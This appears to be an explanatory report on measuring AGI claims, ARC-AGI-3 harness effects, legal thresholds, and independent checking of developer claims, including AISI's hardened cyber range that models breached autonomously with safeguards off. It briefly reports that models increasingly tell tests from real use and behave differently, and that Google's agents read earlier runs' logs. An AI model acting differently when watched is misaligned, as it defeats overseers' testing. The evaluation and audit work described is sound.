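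Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made it look as if OpenAI had improved its model about thirteenfold in two months. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web's correction to its own launch coverage, pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

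The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in ARC Prize's December results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in the Standard harness, 81.2%, so which company leads also depends on the harness.

People outside the developer can change a model's score too. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what it sees, and uses the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33%, without retraining. The team reported the higher figure itself, and it reran the games with low scores and kept the better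 attempt, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller, though even a much smaller gain would be too large to ignore.

### Why a perfect score would not settle it

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games it uses to test for this have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action always has the same effect. Starting a business or raising a child has none of these features. Failure at the games would show that a system lacks an ability people have, but success would leave most human skills untested.

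The efficiency result also depends on whether one counts actions or money. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded. But a full run cost thousands of dollars, while ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

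ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Accusing it of moving the goalposts would be mostly unfair, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it presents each new version as a measure of the gap that remains. But because there is always another version to come, governments can't use the series to determine when AGI has arrived.

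Marcus reached a similar conclusion about Astra's score on the day the model was released. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long promoted. But he wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Psychologists would call this a doubt about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can give the same result every time and still lack construct validity. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history quiz meant to test memory, which instead measures search ability if the system can use the internet. The Standard harness raises a similar question, because a low score might come from poor reasoning about the games or from poor note-taking.

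Tests designed for people need care when used on AI models, because a high score on one test is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's. In people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who does well at one kind of mental task will usually do fairly well at others. This is largely why an hour of puzzles can reveal something about a person's abilities in general. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

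Developers can also hide a weakness by working around it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies use very long inputs to compensate for a model's inability to store memories, and internet search to compensate for its unreliable recall. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality that breaks down in work lasting days or weeks. A model may also score well because it saw the questions, or close copies, in training, which testers can check for by rewording them. The best evidence that a test is valid would be that a model's scores predict how well it does in real jobs. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown this for their ten faculties.

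### The argument that AGI is already here

Some researchers think no further test is necessary. In a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that existing systems were already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the commentary and includes replies from other philosophers.

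In their commentary, Chen and his co-authors use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they judge machines the way people judge each other, from behaviour and conversation. They argue that language models already do more than we expect of any one person we call intelligent. They answer the objection that the models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would have counted as intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. They answer the objection that the models have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

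The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from intelligent behaviour to intelligence. In principle, a table listing a good reply to every possible question would behave intelligently without having any intelligence. He compares the problem to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that the shop also stocks convincing fakes. Likewise, we know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so it isn't prejudice to take that into account.

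Other critics focus on the definition. Daniel Story objects that the commentary defines general intelligence by comparison with humans, then accuses critics of human-centred bias when they mention human abilities that the models lack. Will Conner thinks that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the Delphi comparison assumes without argument that it does not.

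Regulators don't need to resolve Maudlin's objection, because a bank needs protection from a model that can break into it whether the model is intelligent or a very large lookup table. Conner's objection has practical consequences, because a system that sets its own goals poses different risks from one that only answers questions, and testers can look for that difference.

Another objection that testers can investigate is Elisa Freschi's point that children learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. The commentary's answer is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but someone who learns quickly is more likely to cope with a game they have never seen. The evidence on learning speed has changed since the commentary appeared. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person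 to learn most of ARC-AGI-3's games, although it had a vast amount of training beforehand.

Other researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubt that even people have general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues argue that evolution made humans good at a limited set of tasks and that we overlook our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since it is not hard to write a program that easily beats him.

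Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses being general with being universal. Hassabis argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what a person does learn in a lifetime.

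One proposal would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and would measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Speed of learning is easier to measure than generality. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, which is much the same problem as with the definitions it would replace. For legislators, the dispute is mainly a reason to avoid the word "general". A statute can compare a system with adults on a stated list of tasks without taking a position on whether adults have general intelligence.

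### Could a legal duty depend on one of these measures?

None of these measures is good enough to use in deciding whether a company may release a model. A legal test has to give the same result whoever runs it. Levels of AGI has no agreed tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues allow graders to differ, and the Marcus and Brundage tasks need a panel of judges. Burnell and colleagues have the soundest design, with secret tasks, outside auditors and a human sample, but several of the tests it needs don't exist.

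ARC-AGI-3 has an independent organisation running it and a precise scoring rule. Yet a legal threshold of 80% in September 2026 would have covered or exempted Astra depending on the harness. If the law counted the best score in any harness, a model could come under it months after release because other people had written better software around it. That might be the right result, since the public would face the stronger system, but the developer couldn't have planned for it. And if a legislature had chosen 50% in March, when no frontier model had reached 1%, a model would have crossed that threshold within six months.

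Legal consequences would also change how developers behave. A company that wants to announce AGI benefits from a lenient rule, such as one that averages scores across domains. A company that wants to avoid a legal duty would prefer a rule based on the model's weakest domain, because it could stay below the threshold by leaving the model bad at recognising musical rhythms. Researchers devising these measures mostly had to worry about inflated scores, but a regulator would also have to worry about deliberately low ones.

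A more basic problem for safety laws is that the stricter measures of general intelligence give most weight to what a system does badly, while the danger usually comes from what it does well. The hypothetical model with poor memory would score 10 under the weakest-domain rule even if it were the best in the world at hacking. Tests of specific dangerous abilities are a better basis for safety duties.

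The measures could support a modest duty to disclose. A law could require developers of frontier models to publish results by domain on a named set of tests, along with the harness, reasoning effort and cost of each run. It could also require any company that announces AGI to state which definition it is using and how the model scored against it. A flawed test would do limited damage under such a law, because a misleading score would lead to some unnecessary paperwork or misinformed news coverage. The law would need to let an agency replace tests as models saturate them, which took about six months for ARC-AGI-3.

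## Who can check a developer's claim, and how?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, outsiders had no agreed way to test whether AGI had arrived, but they could test the company's "critical" rating for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on December 1, 2026. It found that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could both break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help.

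Checking a developer's claim of general intelligence takes seven steps. The checker states the claim in a form that testing could disprove, gets access to the model, chooses tasks the model has not seen, draws out its full ability, repeats the runs, has others replicate the result, and publishes it. Each step can go wrong, and some errors make the model look more capable than it is, while others make it look less capable.

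### Stating the claim and getting the model

OpenAI sets out two ways for a model to reach its critical threshold. One is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. The other is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The second is easier to test, because a checker can build a hardened target, set a goal and see whether the model gets in. The first doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and testing it means attacking software that people rely on.

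Before the release, OpenAI had written only that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". That was a sensible basis for precautions, but no test could have disproved it, because a tester who failed to break in would not have ruled out the ability. A checker needs a claim that the model can do a specific thing under specific conditions.

Access is harder for an outsider to arrange. The public version of a model refuses many requests for help with hacking, so a tester who used it would measure the model's refusals as well as its ability. AISI says in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. An outside tester has to get such a version from the developer, who can provide it late, limit access to a few days, or refuse.

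AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Four days is enough for a model that usually finishes a run within a day. It would have been tight for GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours, unless the testers ran many copies at once. The developer may also change a model between testing and release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cyber requests, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

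Testing with the safeguards off was the right way to check the rating, which is about what the model can do. The test also shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the public product is. The main evidence on that comes from OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still got through. AISI's test neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's figure.

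### A network with no planted way in

A test is worth little if the model has already seen the answers. Hacking exercises have a further problem, because their designers usually leave a weakness on purpose so that the exercise can be solved. A model may then succeed by recognising the kind of weakness that designers tend to plant.

AISI's earlier simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, had planted routes, but its newest one, Zero Energy, had none. The range was new, so the models could not have trained on a solution, and they had no internet access during the test.

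Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and protective software on the machines.

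Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login to the company's systems. AISI told the models only the objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research section. The hash would give a model control of the Windows machines there.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour is better evidence for the "new kind of attack" in OpenAI's definition than the success rate,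 because a model could also succeed every time by repeating a well-known trick.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected the range to last much longer. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Those tasks test single skills, whereas a range requires a model to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

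GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish The Last Ones, on a network without active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos later did better on the same range and became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

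| Model | Range | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
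| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI thinks Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference, so the table doesn't give a rate of progress. It does show that running a test takes far fewer resources than building one. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000, while AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a checker that takes five months to prepare a test, and can use it for only one generation of models, will struggle to keep up.

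### What made the attack easier

The headline figure of 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some news coverage compared those five hours with AISI's five months. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent the five months building the test, not trying to pass it, so the comparison is not between human and AI attackers.

A more serious problem was a mistake in the network's router, which let a model forge connections that appeared to come from inside the company. The model could then reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

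The mistake somewhat weakens the support for OpenAI's rating, because the definition requires an attack from start to finish and the models could skip some of the early steps. AISI still concluded that its results support the rating. That seems reasonable, since real attackers often get inside a network by tricking an employee, and the harder part of this network lay behind the outer machines. But the test did not show how often the models could get in from outside. AISI plans to test this separately in its next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

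Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a competent security team many chances to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. The models also had no reason to hide their activity. The results therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after a response began or do lasting damage. Even a 100% success rate on an unmonitored network doesn't establish how often they would succeed on a monitored one.

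Zorz lists other differences from a real company. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. These last features could make an attack easier or harder. A small network has less to search but also fewer ways in, and real companies often have old, forgotten systems that are easier to attack than anything in Zero Energy.

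### Why failures prove less than successes

Recovering the right password hash even once, without help or cheating, shows that a model can do so under those conditions, but failing shows only that it didn't succeed that time, with those tools and that budget. AISI therefore describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Repeating the test narrows the uncertainty, but slowly. Suppose a model has the same chance p of success in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

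(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model could fail 20 out of 20 runs and still have a true success rate of about 13.9%.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 14% success rate is dangerous if attempts are cheap. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 runs and cost around $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. A government could afford that, but it might struggle to fit 300 runs into a four-day visit.

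The formula also assumes that the test works properly. If a faulty tool makes every run fail, 300 failures are no more informative than one. The limit applies only to the set-up the testers used, so a negative result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out a model's full ability. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. The same model's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games rose about sevenfold when outsiders gave it a better harness. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might be able to continue a run after the model got stuck. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently during tests.

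Recording partial progress makes a failure more informative. Mythos failed 7 of its first 10 attempts at The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An official who saw only the 3 successes might have underestimated how close the danger was.

Small samples also make comparisons between models unreliable. The newer version of Mythos solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be luck. But all of those runs were on one network, Zero Energy. They show that the Astra models can reliably solve it, and give much less idea of what proportion of hardened networks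 the models could enter.

### A second opinion, and publication

Exact replication is difficult when the test has to stay secret. If AISI released Zero Energy, other teams could repeat the experiment, but developers could also train on it and attackers could study what worked. In practice, another team can test the same model on different tasks instead.

Irregular, a private company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's sets of tests. One set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware, so it is closer than Zero Energy to the first part of OpenAI's definition.

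| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both checks found that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor. They differ on how close it is to the limit, since Astra solved every completed run of AISI's hardest range but none of Irregular's hardest challenges. Its failures on Irregular's challenges leave the first part of the definition unconfirmed, but they don't refute the critical rating, because a model can meet the second part without the first. Irregular's difficulty labels also need some caution, because what people consider difficult is not a good guide to what is difficult for these models. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium.

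AISI published a technical report that described the test's faults at length, including the router mistake, so readers could work out which conclusions the mistake affected. Publishing only "the results support the rating" would have been just as accurate but much less useful. However, the results appeared almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Until then, customers and most governments had to rely on OpenAI's word.

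Published results can also mislead by omission. If developers can veto the release of results, or stop inviting checkers who embarrass them, the published record will be more favorable to them than the full record. A contract signed before the test begins, committing both sides to publish the results, would prevent much of this.

### Comparing the checkers

A developer normally publishes its results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Government institutes, security agencies and private companies can check those results, but they differ in what they can see and what they can tell the public.

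| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, in a system card | Full, for as long as it likes | None | High, with the best knowledge of the model | Publishes what it chooses |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | No sales at stake, but needs developers' cooperation | High in the fields it specialises in | Can publish methods and faults, though not the test itself |
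| Classified government tests | Early, if the developer volunteers | Separate from the developer, with security interests of its own | Probably high, but outsiders can't judge | Secret |
| Private evaluator or auditor | Set by contract | Depends on who pays | Varies | Set by contract |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gave the model the top danger rating, and AISI's results later supported that rating. Customers and regulators want the company's refusal rate to be high, so outside confirmation matters more for that figure than for the danger rating.

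A government institute that publishes its work is probably the best of these checkers for claims of dangerous abilities. AISI can draw on its experience with more than 30 frontier systems and on the government's cyber specialists, and it doesn't need the developer as a paying customer. But it depends on developers for access. Classified tests, such as those the US National Security Agency uses for its voluntary review, can include secrets that no public test could, but they can't settle a public dispute about a claim.

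Outside researchers could check some claims without special access. For example, they could test whether a model refuses dangerous requests by using the public version, which is open to anyone. The main obstacle is that a company may close the accounts of people who try to get around its safeguards, or sue them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend safe harbours, meaning legal protection for third-party evaluators. Their general principle is "trust but verify", though they note that the science of evaluating AI is still immature. Safe harbours would help researchers check OpenAI's refusal rate but would do little for the critical rating, which requires testing a model with its safeguards off.

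### How much assurance does an audit give?

Auditors can look at more than a model's abilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers propose a system of audits in which third parties rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have secure access to non-public information and would examine how the company uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. AISI's test of Astra covered none of this. A regulator needs an audit, rather than a test on a simulated network, to find out whether a company has a stronger model it hasn't announced or whether its safeguards are switched on for every customer.

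The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, and higher levels justify more confidence in the findings. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", which suggests assurance strong enough for governments that don't trust each other to rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal.

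The grades would be useful because "independently audited" can describe anything from a few days with a restricted model to long-term access to a company's records and staff. The six companies that signed the September accord at the White House have agreed to hire auditors, who have no deadline to finish, but the reported terms don't specify a level of assurance. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise and give the public very different grounds for confidence. However, a grade describes only how thoroughly the auditor looked, and a thorough audit may find that the company's claims are false. If a developer advertised "level 2" without the findings, customers wouldn't know whether the audit supported its claims.

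Payment is a harder problem because an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason not to lose the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives to it. Brundage also founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that AVERI is a think tank and isn't looking for large companies as customers. He said existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, could do the audits.

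AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which may gain business if audits make AI risks easier to insure, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. This doesn't make its proposals wrong, but even the people designing the audits have had to rely on funders with some stake in the subject. Auditors who depend on fees from a few very large clients will face much stronger pressure.

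### Claims that are cheap to check

Some claims can be checked with hardly any of this apparatus. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

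They could check the proof because it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A fairly small program, the kernel, confirms that each line follows from the accepted axioms and earlier lines. Nobody has to trust Anthropic, Alpöge or Claude, or understand how they found the argument. People still have to confirm that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, but this takes far less reading than the proof itself. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running independent checks, which also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines.

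Checking the proof avoids most of the steps needed to test Astra. The claim is exact, the checkers need no access to the model, and elicitation doesn't matter because the proof already exists. One run is enough, anyone with a suitable computer can repeat it, and publishing the proof doesn't invalidate the check.

Lean verified the theorem, but a developer's claim about its model needs a separate check. A checker can't tell from the proof how much of the work Claude did, how many attempts failed or whether it could prove another theorem of similar difficulty. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To verify a claim that Claude can do such work alone, a checker would need the project's records, or access to the model and a new set of unsolved problems.

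Other claims come with evidence that is nearly as easy to check. AISI could compare the password hash a model recovered with the real one, and a software company can run an exploit to see whether it works. A regulator could ask developers for such evidence whenever they announce that a model can do something new, and receive it in confidence if it is dangerous. This would not help when a developer says a model can't do something, because no single proof or password can show that, and the checker has to go back to counting failed runs.

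## How often have developers' capability claims held up?

Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its first checks within a day. Few capability claims hold up as well, partly because few developers give outsiders anything so easy to check. The seven claims below are in roughly chronological order.

| Claim | Evidence at the time | Who checked it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 may be too dangerous to release in full (OpenAI, February 2019) | Samples of its writing | OpenAI and outside researchers | Little sign of misuse |
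| AI diagnoses hard cases far better than doctors (Microsoft, June 2025) | A preprint | Microsoft again, in a peer-reviewed study | Held up, with a smaller lead |
| GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (OpenAI staff, October 2025) | Posts on X | The mathematician who keeps the list of problems | False |
| Agents built an operating system from one prompt (Google, May 2026) | A blog post and a video | Outside researchers, without the code or logs | Unverified |
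| A model disproved the unit distance conjecture (OpenAI, May 2026) | A full proof | Nine mathematicians | Correct |
| Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 targets (Anthropic, 2026) | Laboratory measurements | An outside laboratory | Confirmed |
| Claude agents discovered a new enzyme system (Anthropic, September 2026) | A preprint and laboratory tests | Other biologists have commented on it | Novelty and autonomy disputed |

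### Ten problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that tracks them. On the website, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" one of the problems by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then posted about ten problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Both posts were accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, in a post he later deleted, The Decoder reported. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found existing work, according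 to Futurism.

Nobody at OpenAI ran a new test between Sellke's post and Weil's. Weil, an executive, changed a few words of a true claim about searching the literature and made it a false claim about mathematics. Officials who hear of a result from a company's leadership would benefit from checking how the researchers described it.

In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier". That conclusion has not held up well. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas Day that a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself for the first time, but they learned within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. By January 4 they had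 used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Bloom had been right about Weil's post, but that did not mean AI could not do original mathematics.

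A Google DeepMind team made a more informative claim the same month when it reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Readers could see that the agent had failed on about 97% of them. Most announcements of a success omit the number of attempts it took.

### Work that agents did alone

Also in May 2026, Google wrote in *Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) that a team of AI agents had built a working operating system "from a single prompt". The work took 93 agents and 15,314 calls to the model Gemini 3.5 Flash, and cost $916.92. The system could run the video game Doom, but Google admitted that it lacked many features of a modern operating system and that its code fell short of veteran developers' standards.

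Three days later, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, called the single-prompt claim misleading because Google disclosed halfway through its post that the prompts ran to many thousands of lines. Google's wording suggests that those lines set up the team of agents, so the request itself may have been short. But Google's staff had decided in advance how the agents would divide the work, what would happen when one got stuck and how to catch cheating. Google did not say whether anyone restarted or approved anything during the final run, or how many attempts had failed.

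The agents may also have copied existing work. Their first success came suspiciously fast, and Google found they had been reading conversations from earlier runs. It fixed this and started again. But simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, and Google reported no comparison between those and the agents' code. It didn't release the code, the prompts or the logs. Customers on Google's $200-a-month plan could use the same team of agents to attempt a similar project, but that wouldn't show what happened in Google's own run.

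Rabanser and colleagues still counted the experiment as evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, and they praised Google for publishing the cost. Their conclusion depends on Google having reported the run honestly, but not on what "single prompt" means.

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is harder to resolve. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats look like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

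*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scientists gave Claude one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent noticed repeats while reading raw DNA. Anthropic's scientists later found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not shown that the enzyme was active. Nobody knows what the system, called ART, does.

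Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the viral DNA pattern attributed to Claude was "essentially the same finding" as one in his unpublished research, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The Copenhagen researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Mestre had kept analyses and dissertation drafts in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them. He thinks it more likely that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than Anthropic's account implies. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them.

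If Mestre is right, his work is the best independent evidence that ART exists, which is the narrowest part of Anthropic's claim. It would also mean that Claude did not find ART first, though the agents could still have found it independently. How much people steered the agents is a separate question. In the Anthropic preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues rely on session transcripts that show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA. But someone had to choose the enzyme family, the database and the design of the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A neutral biologist with the research brief, the full transcripts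 and Mestre's dated drafts could probably settle most of the dispute.

### Doctors who could not look anything up

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while experienced doctors got 20% right. The company called this a step on the path to "medical superintelligence". In each simulated case, the doctor or AI system started with a short description, asked questions, ordered tests and then committed to a diagnosis. The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), disclosed that Microsoft had told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other source of medical information, which is a serious limitation of the comparison.

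Microsoft's later study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, made a fairer comparison. The company's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

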